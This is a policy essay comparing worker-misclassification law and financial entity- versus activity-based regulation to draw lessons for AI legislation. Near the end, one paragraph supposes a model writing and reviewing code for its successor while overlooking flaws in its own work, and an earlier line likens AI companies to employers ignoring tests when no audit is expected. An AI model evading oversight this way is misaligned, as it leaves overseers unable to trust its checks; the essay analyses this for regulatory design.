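Companies have continued to misclassify workers even where courts look past labels. The US Internal Revenue Service estimated that 15% of employers misclassified workers in 1984, affecting about 3.4 million people. In 2000 the consultancy Planmatics reported to the Labor Department that, in the states it studied, roughly 10% to 30% of employers audited by state unemployment insurance agencies had misclassified at least some workers.

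Both figures are old, and they count employers, so a company that misclassified one cleaner counts the same as one that misclassified its whole workforce. State agencies also audit some companies because they suspect a problem, which makes misclassification look more common than it is. But auditors can miss workers whom a company pays in cash and never records.

Misclassification rates also depend on the legal test. When California adopted the ABC test, some contractors became misclassified employees even though their work had not changed. A rise in the measured rate can therefore mean that companies are avoiding the law more, or only that the law has become broader.

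These estimates suggest that a good test is not enough to prevent misclassification. An employer that expects no audit or lawsuit may save money by ignoring the test, and an AI company that expected no inspection would be in the same position. The estimates don't show that tests of substance fail, since nobody knows how much misclassification there would be if courts simply accepted the contract.

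### What AB5 did to employment

A broad test can also reduce the amount of work available. In *Assessing the Impact of Worker Reclassification* (2024), Liya Palagashvili and colleagues compared employment in California occupations affected by AB5 with employment elsewhere. They found that self-employment in those occupations fell by about 10.5% and overall employment by about 4.4%. Overall employment would have stayed about the same if AB5 had simply turned contractors into employees, so the drop suggests that some people lost work and did not get jobs in its place.

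That harm is substantial and plausible. A magazine that buys four articles a year from a writer is more likely to find another writer in Nevada than to put the first one on its payroll. But the estimate is uncertain. AB5 took effect in January 2020, weeks before the pandemic, and California's restrictions differed from those of other states, so comparing states can only partly separate the law's effect from the pandemic's. Proposition 22 and the exemptions also make it harder to tell which workers the law covered at any given time. The study came from the Mercatus Center, a research centre that generally favours lighter regulation, which is a reason to check the method but not to dismiss the result.

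The employment figures also leave out any gains to workers who kept their jobs and became entitled to overtime or sick pay, so they don't show whether AB5 was worthwhile. They are still a reason to be cautious about broad presumptions in AI law. If a rule presumed that anyone who fine-tuned a model was its provider, large companies could pay lawyers to rebut the presumption, while a two-person firm might stop offering its product.

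### Four federal changes in six years

The US federal test has been unstable for a different reason. The Act has no definition of an independent contractor, so the Labor Department issues rules on how to weigh the factors, and its view has changed with each administration:

- **January 2021:** The department named two "core" factors, control and the opportunity for profit or loss, which would usually outweigh the others. It withdrew the rule in May, after a change of president.
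- **March 2022:** A federal court in Texas struck down the withdrawal and held that the 2021 rule had been in effect all along.
- **January 2024:** The department replaced it with a rule that listed six factors. The Department of Labor's *Employee or Independent Contractor Classification Under the Fair Labor Standards Act* (2024) gave none of them a predetermined weight.
- **May 2025:** The department stopped using the 2024 rule in its own investigations, although the rule still applied in private lawsuits.
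- **February 2026:** It proposed going back to the two core factors, with a few changes.

The Department of Labor announced the final version of that proposal on 19 November 2026 and describes it as substantially similar to the 2021 version. It takes effect on 22 January 2027, according to WisBusiness' *New federal rule reduces ambiguity for worker classification* (2026), which reports on an analysis by the law firm Michael Best. The firm's lawyers expect that such rules may continue to "swing back and forth", though they also see growing agreement among businesses that they need a predictable framework. Before the rule was final, Foley & Lardner's *Reclassifying Employees to Independent Contractors Just Became Easier* (2026) compared the changes to a ping-pong match.

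Business groups welcomed the new rule. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) argues that the 2024 version left employers unsure whether they had classified their workers properly. In its proposal, the Labor Department gives the example of a woman who works from home, sets her own schedule, turns down projects when she likes and negotiates her pay with several companies. Control and profit suggest that she is a contractor. But her work may be integral to one company's business, her relationship with it is continuous and she has invested little, so the 2024 rule left her status unclear. The new rule makes her case much easier because it treats control and profit as core factors and gives them more weight.

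The two core factors may point in different directions for the courier, who has some control over his work but little chance to earn more except by working harder. If they do, the other factors matter, and they mostly suggest that he is an employee. His reliance on Dynamex for income would not decide the matter. Holecek, Kilberg and Kolesk (2026), in *How DOL Rule Would Preserve App Based Contractor Work*, stress that the proposal's test is dependence for work, not for income, so someone who earns most of their money through one app could still be a contractor.

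The changes have probably altered fewer outcomes than one would expect from the arguments about them. All three rules kept economic dependence as the basic test, and the department says that the 2024 rule cited no case in which other factors outweighed the two core ones when both core factors favored the same classification. The changes are still expensive for employers, who have to review their contracts each time. Companies in California must also satisfy the ABC test, because the federal rule does not override state law.

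AI laws could easily develop the same problem. The FRONTIER Act, for example, would leave the definition of a "substantial modification" to a regulator. A new administration could change that definition without a vote in Congress, and a company that had just reorganised to comply might have to reorganise again.

### Facts that are expensive to change

The most useful lesson for AI law from the courier example is that some facts are much easier to change than others. Dynamex could easily let him plan his own route, but it could not stop being a delivery company. A test of substance resists avoidance best when it depends on facts that are hard to change. An employer that uses software to rank thousands of applicants and interviews only those near the top can't easily change that practice without losing the benefit of the software. It can much more easily have a recruiter click "approve" on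 each ranking, so the law shouldn't depend on whether one does.

The burden of proof should usually fall on the party that has the records. An employer can log which rankings its recruiters saw and how often they departed from those rankings, but a rejected applicant cannot find out. The presumption should also be narrow enough that a small firm can rebut it cheaply, perhaps by asking the regulator for a ruling before it launches a product. Otherwise the law may discourage harmless uses, as AB5 seems to have discouraged some freelance work.

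Someone also has to bring the case. Lee had a personal claim and could join with at least 184 other drivers. Where the people at risk can't bring such claims, a regulator has to, and it may rarely be able to apply even an excellent test without early access to the company's records.

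## How companies and legislatures responded to worker reclassification

A company that can no longer rely on the wording of a contract has other ways to avoid an employer's duties. Delivery and ride-hailing platforms have tried several since 2016. Deliveroo changed the terms on which its riders worked in Britain. Uber and Lyft financed a campaign to change the law in California, and German platforms put other companies between themselves and their couriers. Glovo eventually decided to employ its riders in Spain. The results help explain why a 2024 EU directive on platform work includes some duties that apply whether or not a worker is an employee.

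### Deliveroo's substitution clause

In October 2016 a London tribunal found that Uber's drivers were "workers", in the case that later reached the UK Supreme Court as *Uber v Aslam*. The next month the Independent Workers Union of Great Britain asked Deliveroo to recognise it for collective bargaining on behalf of riders in Camden and Kentish Town. Deliveroo refused, and the union applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, which can order an employer to recognise a union. The committee could order recognition only if the riders were workers, which under the statute meant they had agreed to do the work "personally".

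On 11 May 2017, shortly before the hearing, Deliveroo introduced new contracts that let riders send somebody else to make a delivery without asking first. Wolters Kluwer's *Not Delivering*, a critical commentary on the case, reports that this clause decided the outcome because the committee concluded that riders who could send a substitute had not agreed to work personally. The committee also said that Deliveroo was allowed to change the contract even if it did so to defeat the union's claim.

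Hardly anyone used the clause. The committee heard of two riders who had, from a group of at least 100. One regularly sent a substitute and kept 15% to 20% of the fee. The other had handed one job to someone else after accepting it, though the union's barrister questioned whether that account was plausible.

The High Court considered most of the union's challenge unarguable and allowed only the argument that the decision breached Article 11 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects the right to form trade unions. The UK Supreme Court unanimously rejected that argument too in *Independent Workers Union of Great Britain v Central Arbitration Committee and another* (2023). It held that an almost unlimited right to send a substitute was "totally inconsistent" with an employment relationship. Riders could also turn down orders, stay offline and work for competitors without losing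 their contracts.

Deliveroo succeeded where Uber failed partly because it changed its practice as well as its contract, and really did let riders send someone else in their place. This probably made little difference to its business, since most people who can ride a bicycle can deliver a pizza, but it was decisive under the statute.

Gwyneth Pitt, writing on the UK Labour Law Blog (2024), points out that riders barely needed the substitution clause, because anyone who didn't want to work could log off. She argues that courts should look at how often riders use substitutes and treat this as one factor among several. The Dutch Supreme Court came closer to this approach in March 2023, when it disregarded similar clauses and found that Deliveroo's couriers were employees. The British riders might have done better if their case had come after the Supreme Court's ruling on Uber, though Pitt considers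 that far from certain.

### Proposition 22

Ride-hailing companies had little chance of passing California's ABC test, because driving passengers is their usual business. In November 2020, ten months after AB5 took effect, voters exempted app-based drivers from the test by approving Proposition 22. According to Foley's *California Supreme Court Upholds App-Based Driver Worker Classification Statute*, these drivers count as independent contractors if the company meets certain conditions, including limits on what it can dictate to them.

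A trial court struck down Proposition 22. An appeals court restored most of it, as Justia's *Law Classifying Gig Workers as Contractors Upheld in California Supreme Court* explains, and on 25 July 2024 the state's Supreme Court unanimously upheld the part that makes drivers contractors. California's constitution gives the legislature power over compensation for injured workers, and the court held that this did not stop voters from legislating on the same subject. It did not decide whether Proposition 22 improperly limits what the legislature can do in future.

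Horvitz & Levy's *Supreme Court rejects a challenge to Prop. 22, defers judgment on another* (2024) describes Uber and Lyft as heavy funders of Prop. 22. Campaigning publicly to change the law is different from hiding an employment relationship behind a contract. But the campaign suggests a drawback of tests that companies cannot get around by changing details, because companies then have more reason to spend money on removing them. Colorado's first AI law did not last even as long as AB5 did for drivers, since the legislature replaced it before it took effect.

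### Subcontracting in German food delivery

In Germany, food-delivery platforms have largely accepted that couriers are employees, but have arranged for subcontractors to employ them. *The Regulatory Implications of Subcontracting Practices in Germany's Location-Based Platforms*, a 2026 article, traces the change. Uber Eats has used only subcontractors since it entered the German market in 2021. Wolt soon began replacing its directly employed couriers with subcontractors' staff, and Lieferando started to do the same in May 2025. By early 2026, the grocery service Flink was the only platform in the sector that still employed all its couriers.

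Subcontracting is cheaper for platforms, makes it easier to cut staff and removes a legal risk. German law has no clear list of criteria for identifying false self-employment, and a platform that misjudges a courier's status can face large liabilities. If a subcontractor employs the courier, the platform no longer has to defend a claim that the courier is self-employed. The platform's app can still allocate jobs, monitor performance and influence earnings.

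The courier's contract may now classify them correctly and still provide little protection. Subcontractors often pass the work to others, so couriers may not know who employs them. Some employers use a "mini-job" contract, which caps declared pay at €603 a month and reduces the employer's social insurance costs, then pay the rest of the wages in cash. Fairwork, a research project that rates platforms' working conditions, also found working days of up to 15 hours. Couriers reported that platforms deleted their accounts when they tried to set up a works council.

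Other platforms may have been preparing for EU legislation. According to an essay on Verfassungsblog, a legal blog, more platforms in Europe had experimented with subcontracting since the European Commission proposed its directive in 2021. The timing doesn't prove that the proposal caused the change, but a company that expects to lose the argument that its workers are self-employed has good reason to switch to an arrangement that depends less on it.

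### Liability along the chain or a duty to employ

Legislators can respond to subcontracting by making the company at the top of the chain liable for what its subcontractors fail to pay. German law already does this for minimum wages and social insurance contributions in construction, meat processing and parcel delivery. If a subcontractor disappeared owing a courier €400, the courier could claim the minimum-wage part of that debt from the company that commissioned the work. However, the courier would first have to report the problem and identify the companies in the chain. Authorities also need enough inspectors to follow up such reports, and Berlin probably does not have enough, according to the article on German platforms.

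The alternative is to require platforms to employ couriers directly. *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) supports this approach and reports that the Bundesrat, which represents Germany's states, has called for it in food delivery. The model is a 2020 law that banned subcontracted labour in the core of the meat industry. Germany's Constitutional Court rejected a challenge to that law on 27 January 2026, holding that banning contract labour for slaughtering and cutting was compatible with companies' freedom to conduct their business.

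*A window of opportunity at risk* (Witzak, 2026) argues that legal duties should fall on whoever organises and controls the work, regardless of intermediaries. A duty to employ directly would be a fairly simple way to apply this principle, because a courier could tell from the logo on the app who owed the wages. *Die Essenslieferdienste waren auf der Tagesordnung im Bundesrat* (Sell, 2026) reports that the lawyers Anneliese Kärcher and Manfred Walser see this clarity as the basis for enforcing workers' rights effectively.

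Stefan Greiner, a labour lawyer whom Sell also cites, fears that the court's decision will encourage politicians to dictate how companies in other industries organise themselves. The worry is reasonable because a ban also stops subcontractors that pay properly, whereas chain liability costs the company at the top little if its subcontractors obey the law. The case for a ban therefore depends on how badly chain liability works in practice, and the layered subcontracting in German food delivery is fairly strong evidence that it would work badly there.

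Germany had not adopted the ban by the start of December 2026. The states' labour ministers had called for it in November 2025, and Noerr's *Platform Economy* (2025) reported the next month that the federal labour minister, Bärbel Bas, was considering it. Most of the debate concerns food delivery, but ride-hailing platforms in Germany also rely on subcontractors, and a ban limited to food delivery would not cover Uber's drivers.

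### Spain's rider law and Glovo

A company may eventually agree to treat its workers as employees, but this can take years. Spain's Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that riders for Glovo, a food-delivery app, were employees. In 2021 Spain's "rider law" introduced a presumption that riders for delivery platforms are employees. Glovo still kept using self-employed riders. In December 2024 its parent company, Delivery Hero, announced that Glovo would move to employing them.

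*EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) reports that by December 2026 the Spanish authorities were seeking about €450 million from Glovo in social security contributions and fines. The growing cost of keeping the old model probably mattered more than the presumption of employment, since Glovo had already lost in the Supreme Court before the presumption existed. A rule that looks hard to avoid may not change a company's behaviour until breaking it becomes expensive enough.

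The rider law is also narrow. Parekh and Bell, in *EU Platform Work Directive*, quote a Spanish lawyer who notes that the law's presumption covers only delivery, not ride-hailing or home services. The EU directive applies to all platform work.

### The directive's presumption of employment

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), usually called the Platform Work Directive, gave member states until 2 December 2026 to put its rules into national law. They must create a rebuttable presumption of employment, which works in three steps:

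1. A worker, or an authority that suspects misclassification, starts proceedings.
2. If the facts indicate that the platform directs and controls the work, the law presumes that the worker is its employee.
3. The platform can defeat the presumption only by proving that the relationship is not one of employment under national law.

The decision must rest mainly on how people actually do the work, including how the platform uses algorithms to organise it. For contracts that already existed on the deadline, the presumption covers only the period from that date. The presumption doesn't automatically apply in tax, criminal or social security proceedings, although states may extend it to them. A courier could therefore use the presumption to win holiday pay, while the social security authority would still have to prove its case without it.

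Each EU member state decides which facts trigger the presumption of employment, and that choice largely determines whether the presumption helps workers. Wolters Kluwer's *Implementing the Presumption of Employment of the Platform Work Directive* describes how the EU arrived at this compromise. In 2021 the Commission proposed that a case would have to meet two of five criteria. The Council, where national governments negotiate, wanted three of seven. The European Parliament wanted no criteria, so that everyone working through a platform would be presumed an employee from the start. The final directive contains no EU-wide list of criteria.

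Suppose an app sets a courier's pay, assigns her deliveries and suspends couriers who refuse too many. In a state with the Parliament's version of the employment presumption, she would only have to show that she worked through the platform, and the company would then have to prove that she was independent. Another state might require her to prove all three forms of control first. A court that accepted that proof would probably have found her to be an employee anyway, so the presumption would hardly help. In either state, she would also have to start the case herself, despite the cost and the risk of losing her account.

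Greece adopted a presumption that some platform workers are self-employed. According to the Wolters Kluwer post, this is incompatible with the directive, which requires a presumption that helps workers.

Deliveroo's use of substitution clauses might survive in some countries too. Barry Reynolds, an Irish lawyer quoted by Parekh and Bell, says that people who do not provide their services personally cannot be employees, and he expects platforms to rebut the presumption in many Irish cases. Pitt warned while the directive was still a proposal that it might not stop companies from using these clauses. Workers have a good reply under the final text, because a court that looks mainly at the actual work should give little weight to a right that almost nobody uses. But if Irish law still requires employees to provide their services personally, a genuine and widely used right to send substitutes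 could defeat a worker's claim to be an employee.

Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, according to a count by the news site EUobserver (Haász, 2026). Around ten other states had completed consultations or published plans, while Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers employment status. The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli listed eight countries, including Germany, that had not published a draft. The presumption therefore has no track record yet, and workers in most of the EU still have to rely on existing national law.

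### Rules on algorithms that ignore employment status

The directive also regulates algorithmic management, which means using software to allocate jobs, set pay, monitor people or suspend their accounts. Some of these rules are status-neutral duties, which protect any "person performing platform work", regardless of the type of contract or what the parties call it. Other rules protect only a "platform worker", who must have an employment relationship or be someone the law treats as having one.

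| Articles | What the platform must do | Whom the rule protects |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Not process certain data, such as emotional state or private conversations | Everyone doing platform work, including applicants |
| 8 | Assess the data-protection risks and seek workers' views | Everyone doing platform work |
| 9 | Disclose its automated systems and how they affect people | Everyone doing platform work, including applicants |
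| 10 | Oversee the systems and leave decisions to suspend or dismiss to a human | Everyone doing platform work |
| 11 | Explain automated decisions and review them on request | Everyone doing platform work except "business users" |
| 12 | Assess and prevent risks to health and safety | Employees only |
| 13–14 | Inform and consult staff about new or changed systems | Employees only |

Under these rules, even a self-employed courier can ask the platform to explain why it suspended her account and to review the decision within two weeks. The platform itself also owes these duties to couriers who work through a subcontractor, because the definition of platform work includes people who have a contract with an intermediary. A courier employed by a subcontractor in Berlin would therefore have the same rights against the platform once Germany implements the directive.

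The exception in Article 11 brings back some of the old problem. The term "business user" comes from an earlier EU regulation and covers people who use an online intermediary to offer goods or services to consumers in the course of business. A platform could argue that its couriers sell their services directly to diners, much as Uber claimed in its contracts that drivers sold theirs to passengers. If that argument succeeded, the couriers would lose the right to an explanation under the directive, though a human would still have to decide whether to suspend them.

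Article 12's restriction to employees also seems hard to justify, since an algorithm that pushes couriers to ride too fast is just as dangerous for those who are self-employed. The restriction follows existing health and safety law, but it still lets a platform avoid a duty to assess the physical risks of its software by reclassifying couriers as self-employed.

The authorities that enforce EU data-protection law also enforce algorithm rules that concern data protection, and they can impose fines up to the same limit. Simet and Bacciarelli report that Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million in August 2026 for using automated systems to dismiss drivers. The fine was for how Uber made the decisions, so the drivers' employment status does not seem to have been the main issue.

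Britain has recently moved in a similar direction on immigration checks. Companies must check that their employees have the right to work. On 1 October 2026 this duty expanded to cover individual subcontractors and online services that match people with customers, according to Brightmine's *Expanded right to work checks regime*. Companies further up a chain of contracts can also be liable. DLA Piper's *Right to work compliance expands beyond employees* (2026) notes that the change covers substitutes who work in someone else's place and doesn't alter employment law, so a rider can remain self-employed and still need a check.

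Before the law changed, Deliveroo, Uber Eats and Just Eat had introduced voluntary checks on account holders and registered substitutes. The UK government said these checks had led to action on thousands of accounts. Deliveroo's substitution clause helped it avoid collective bargaining, but the clause is much less useful for avoiding a duty that also covers substitutes.

### Which duties can ignore status

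Making a duty status-neutral removes only that duty's cost from what a company saves by relabelling employees as self-employed. Suppose a platform pays €4 an hour more for an employed courier than for a self-employed one, and explaining automated decisions to her costs another 10 cents an hour. If the platform owes explanations only to employees, relabelling the courier saves €4.10 an hour. If it owes them to all couriers, relabelling her still saves €4. She keeps her right to an explanation, but the platform has almost as much reason as before to call her self-employed.

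Legislators could make the expensive duties apply regardless of worker status too, but some of them depend on the employment relationship for good reason. Few people would want a householder to owe sick pay to a plumber who came to fix a tap. Many AI safety duties don't need to depend on legal status in this way. Testing hiring software for bias is useful whether an employer built the software or bought it, so a legislature could require the test without first deciding whether the employer is a provider or a deployer.

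The law must still specify who carries out the duty. The directive assigns it to the platform. Article 3 also requires states to give people who work through intermediaries the same protection as those with a direct contract. Where appropriate, states must use joint and several liability, which lets a worker claim the full amount from either company. The wording leaves national governments a lot of discretion. The Commission must pay particular attention to intermediaries when it reviews the directive by December 2029.

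Identifying the company in control doesn't always help the worker. In Brave New Europe's *The scourge of sub-contracting in Europe*, Silvia Borelli describes Italian cases where courts treated Amazon as the real employer of its subcontractors' drivers because it controlled them through its algorithms. These were criminal proceedings, and although Amazon had to pay and reorganise its business, the drivers gained no right to a job with it.

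Companies can sometimes avoid a test based on substance rather than legal form by bringing in another company, because the test usually examines one relationship at a time. An employer that wanted to avoid a deployer's duties could pay a recruitment agency to run the hiring software and send over a shortlist. Even a court that examined the employer's conduct closely could find that it had never used the software. If the duty to test the software applied whenever it ranked job applicants, and both companies were liable, the employer would not escape the duty by hiring the agency. Each company might assume that the other had done the testing, so the law should let them agree in writing who does it but hold both liable if neither does.

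## Does the danger lie in one activity or in a combination? Evidence from finance

An employer that hands its hiring software to a recruitment agency splits one activity between two companies. Banks pose the opposite problem because they combine several activities in one company, and each can look harmless to a regulator who examines it separately. Financial regulators have argued for years about whether to write rules for each activity or for the whole firm. This debate matters for AI because Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal to regulate large developers as organisations relies partly on a comparison with banks.

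### What each kind of rule constrains

In *Entity-based vs activity-based regulation* (2022), Borio, Claessens and Tarashev of the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation of central banks, complain that imprecise terms have hindered this debate. They define an activity-based rule as one that constrains a single activity regardless of what else the firm does, and an entity-based rule as one that constrains a combination of activities inside one firm.

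A limit on loan-to-value ratios is activity-based. If the limit is 80%, a lender can offer at most $320,000 against a $400,000 house, whether or not it also takes deposits or trades derivatives. The house could lose 15% of its value and still be worth more than the loan. In practice such limits may apply only to banks, in which case other lenders can exceed them.

A bank's minimum capital requirement is entity-based. It requires the bank to fund at least a set share of its risk-weighted assets with capital, which is shareholders' money that the bank never has to repay. The rule therefore connects how the bank raises money with how it lends.

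The choice between activity-based and entity-based rules depends on where the failure starts. According to the abstract of *Entity-based vs activity-based regulation* (2022), activity-based rules are justified when an activity can fail even if the firms performing it do not, while entity-based rules are justified when the failure of firms causes the activity to fail.

Derivatives trading shows how an activity can fail while the firms survive. Traders must post cash, called margin, against possible losses, and more when prices swing. In March 2020 this led firms to hold on to their cash, which can disrupt trading for everyone even if no firm is close to bankruptcy. Borio and colleagues add that an activity-based rule is better only if regulators can constrain the activity effectively without considering the rest of the firm.

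Regulators sometimes mislabel their rules. The Financial Stability Board, an international body, called its approach to investment funds activity-based. But Borio and colleagues point out that key rules for these funds set minimum liquidity and limit borrowing across a fund's whole balance sheet, much as bank rules do.

These definitions do not determine what triggers the obligations. A legislature could use a spending threshold and then regulate only one activity, such as releasing models. Evidence from finance about dangerous combinations of activities is therefore only indirectly relevant to whether size should trigger a developer's duties.

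### Long loans and overnight borrowing

Suppose a finance company has made $100 million of five-year loans to small businesses. Its shareholders provided $5 million, and it borrowed the other $95 million in overnight loans, so its creditors can ask for their money back any morning. All the businesses are repaying on time.

A rumour leads some creditors to withdraw $20 million. The company has no spare cash, and nobody will buy five-year loans in an afternoon for more than 80 cents on the dollar. It has to sell $25 million of loans to raise the $20 million, and the $5 million loss wipes out its shareholders' money. It now has $75 million of loans and $75 million of debt. If the remaining creditors also value those loans at 80 cents on the dollar, they will count only $60 million of assets against the $75 million they are owed, and each will want to withdraw first.

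Two other companies each share one half of this arrangement, and both survive the same rumour:

| | Loans funded by ten-year bonds | Treasury bills funded overnight | Loans funded overnight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | $100m of business loans | $100m of Treasury bills | $100m of business loans |
| Debt | $95m, due in ten years | $95m, due tomorrow | $95m, due tomorrow |
| Shareholders' money | $5m | $5m | $5m |
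| Creditors want $20m back | They have to wait | It sells $20m of bills at about full price | It sells $25m of loans for $20m |
| Shareholders' money afterwards | $5m | About $5m | Nothing |

A rule about loan quality would not have saved the third company, because its loans were good. A ban on overnight borrowing would have saved it, but would also have closed the second company, which was safe. A capital requirement of 10% is better targeted. With $10 million from shareholders and $90 million of debt, the third company would lose the same $5 million and have $5 million left. A liquidity requirement that made the company keep $20 million of its assets in cash could also work.

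The damage can spread to other firms. If rivals hold similar loans, a sale at 80 cents lowers the value of theirs too. Money and Banking's *Improving resilience* warns that such fire sales can cut off credit to healthy businesses. Borio and colleagues therefore recommend using both kinds of rule, which they call a belt-and-braces approach. Loan-to-value limits reduce mortgage losses, and capital requirements help a bank survive the losses that still occur.

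### "Same activity, same risk, same regulation"

Many people in finance would prefer rules that follow the activity. Suppose a bank's subsidiary and a technology company both run payment apps. Only the subsidiary is subject to capital rules that cover the whole banking group, so the bank complains that it pays more to provide the same service. Regulators who like the slogan "same activity, same regulation" have a different reason, which is to stop firms from carrying on a regulated activity while staying outside the rules. Supporters of function-based triggers for AI make much the same argument.

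Fernando Restoy, who chaired the Bank for International Settlements' Financial Stability Institute, accepts the slogan for some purposes. In *Regulating fintech* (2021), a speech to a European Parliament working group, he finds no good reason for consumer protection or anti-money-laundering rules to treat firms differently. Customers need to know the fee for a transfer whichever firm makes it, and a suspicious payment is equally suspicious whether it goes through an app or a bank.

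However, he rejects the slogan when it comes to financial stability. One company might lend its shareholders' money to small businesses while another lends them the public's deposits. The lending is the same, but only the second company has depositors who may all want their money back at once.

*Fintech regulation* (Restoy, 2021) considers two ways to give every provider of a service the same rules. Regulators could require all of them to hold a banking licence, but that would burden payment companies that take no deposits and would protect banks from competition. Regulators could instead split the bank rules into separate requirements for payments, lending and deposits, but then nobody would be responsible for the danger of combining deposits with risky lending. Restoy concludes that equal treatment of competitors is desirable only once regulators have secured more important aims, including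 stability.

This seems right for banks, and the invented balance sheets show why. It also explains why bank rules apply to a group's consolidated accounts. A bank that moves its lending into a subsidiary gains little, because the subsidiary's loans still count. The aggregation rules in California and New York similarly reduce what AI developers can gain by moving work into a subsidiary.

Even where one rule covers everyone, regulators may not enforce it equally. Restoy reports a perception that supervisors apply anti-money-laundering rules more strictly to banks than to their rivals. This may be partly because banks are larger and partly because different supervisors oversee different types of firm. A state law on hiring software could have a similar problem if one agency supervised employers and another supervised recruitment agencies.

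Borio and colleagues also reject the common belief that activity-based rules put competitors on an equal footing. They argue that rules meant to protect the whole system should be stricter for firms that perform more of an important activity. A payments rule, for example, might give a provider with 1% of the market a day to restore service after a breakdown, but a provider with 60% only an hour. The rule would still apply only to payments, even though complying would cost the larger firm more. So a legislature can take size into account without regulating whole organisations.

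### Four companies designated and four released

After the 2008 financial crisis, the US Congress gave a group of regulators, the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), a way to deal with both kinds of danger. Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the Council can designate a nonbank financial company for supervision by the Federal Reserve. Designation requires a two-thirds vote that includes the Council's chair, the Treasury secretary. The Council must find that the company's distress, or features such as its size or the "mix of the activities", could threaten US financial stability.

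Its power over activities is much weaker, since it can only recommend that other agencies change their rules. By 2019 it had done this once, in 2012, when it proposed reforms to money market funds. The securities regulator adopted a less aggressive version.

In 2013 and 2014, the Council designated three insurers (AIG, Prudential and MetLife) and General Electric's finance arm. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) describes how all four lost the designation. MetLife won in federal court, and the Council dropped its appeal after a change of administration. The Council voted to release the other three.

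In 2019 FSOC decided to address risky activities first and to consider designating a company only if that did not deal with the risk. It also promised to weigh the costs and benefits of each designation and to assess how likely the company was to get into financial trouble. One argument for the change was that designation put a company at a disadvantage against rivals that sold the same products without the extra rules. In November 2023, under another administration, FSOC's *Guidance on Nonbank Financial Company Determinations* (2023) dropped all three commitments.

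In March 2026 the Council voted unanimously to propose bringing them back. The proposal, which FSOC (2026) published on 30 March, would also raise the standard for designation. A threat would have to be able to inflict "severe damage on the broader U.S. economy", whereas the 2023 framework referred to events that could substantially impair the financial system's ability to support economic activity. A company under review could also avoid designation by fixing the problem, normally within 180 days.

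The proposal had apparently not been finalized by early December 2026, and the 2023 guidance remains in place until it is. U.S. Treasury's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meeting on July 15, 2026* (2026) records that members heard about the public comments and would "continue to work toward finalizing the guidance". The official account of the 29 September meeting, *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026), doesn't mention the proposal.

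These reversals resemble the US Labor Department's changes to its test for contractors, but may have had even less effect. According to American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation*, the Council has not designated a company for over a decade. Yet for the last three years, its guidance has not called for trying an activities-based approach first. CIGFO's *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council's Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026), by a group of federal inspectors general, found that the committee for designations never met between December 2019 and July 2024, although its charter required quarterly meetings. The Council explained that nobody had selected a company for the committee to consider, and the inspectors accepted that other committees were monitoring risks.

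Perhaps no company was dangerous enough to designate. But the record also suggests a weakness in any trigger that depends on officials choosing a company by name, because they must justify the choice, may have to defend it in court and can decline to make it. The Congressional Research Service's *Activities-Based Regulation and Systemic Risk* explains that large banks, by contrast, came under the Act's stricter standards automatically. The thresholds in the FRONTIER Act would also apply automatically.

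### Why neither approach can replace the other

The Council moved towards regulating activities in 2019. In reply, Kress, McCoy and Schwarcz's *Regulating Entities and Activities* (2019) argues that regulators were treating entity-based and activity-based regulation as substitutes when each does something the other cannot.

Kress and colleagues rely mainly on the companies that failed or nearly failed in 2008. The investment banks Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers used many types of short-term borrowing to pay for mortgage securities that were hard to sell. They were like the third company in the table, but on a far larger scale. AIG got into trouble because of how its derivatives business interacted with its securities lending. Kress and colleagues argue that no rule about just one of these activities would have dealt with the combined risk.

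A regulator would arguably find it close to impossible to write a rule for every activity that might cause a run, because short-term borrowing comes in so many forms and because some activities that aren't borrowing can have the same effect. For example, a derivatives contract may require a firm to hand over more and more cash as prices fall. Firms also invent new activities to get around the rules, and can do so faster than they can change what kind of firm they are.

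One strength of activity-based rules is that they can cover firms too small to designate. Hundreds of small funds that hold the same investments can cause a crisis by selling them at the same time, and a rule about the investment applies to all of them. Activity-based rules can also reduce the advantage of moving business to a less regulated type of firm. In the United States, though, this would require a single regulator with power over the activity wherever it takes place, and no such regulator exists. Kress and colleagues warn that without its power to designate companies, the Council would become a "glorified think tank".

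The argument against relying on activities alone is convincing, but the case for designation has less evidence behind it. The four companies were designated for only a few years, and no crisis on the scale of 2008 tested whether designation made them safer. Kress and colleagues also claim that dangerous firms are easier to identify than dangerous activities, but accept that experts disagree about how to identify such firms.

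### Which AI dangers come from a combination

One can apply Borio and colleagues' criterion to AI by asking whether an activity could cause harm even if the organisation behind it were otherwise sound, and whether a rule about that activity alone would prevent the harm.

For hiring software, the answer to both questions is mostly yes. A careful employer with excellent security can still use software that marks down an applicant for a gap in her work history. A tester can find the fault by running sample CVs through the software, without knowing anything else about the employer.

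The harm can also build up across employers, much as losses do across small funds. If forty employers in one city use the same product, an applicant may lose forty chances of a job, even though no single employer has done her much harm. A law that applied only to large organisations could miss all forty employers, while a rule about ranking applicants would cover them. That rule could also require more testing from a vendor whose software ranks most of the city's applicants, just as a payments rule can be stricter for the dominant provider.

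The theft of a developer's secrets, by contrast, is a serious risk only when the developer has both valuable secrets, such as better training methods, and weak security. That developer is in the same position as the company with long loans and overnight debt. Staff permissions can also be dangerous in combination. One engineer may need access to a model's weights, and another may need to be able to switch off the system that logs who copies them. If the developer gives both permissions to one person, that person can take the weights without leaving a record.

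Using AI to do AI research could create a less visible combination. Suppose a developer has its newest model both write code for the next one and check that code for hidden flaws. The model might do well in separate tests of its programming and its reviewing. But if it tends to overlook one kind of flaw in its own work, the check will fail when the code contains that flaw. An outsider could discover this combination only by learning how the developer organises its research, so a rule about either task alone would probably not cover it.

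Help with biological weapons could belong in either group. If a single model can provide it, a legislature can require a test of that model before release, whoever made it. In Ball and Ramakrishnan's example, the danger comes from an agent that can consult a second model trained on secret data, and testing the two separately might not reveal it. Legislators can't know in advance which case they will face, so they have good reason to adopt both kinds of rule.

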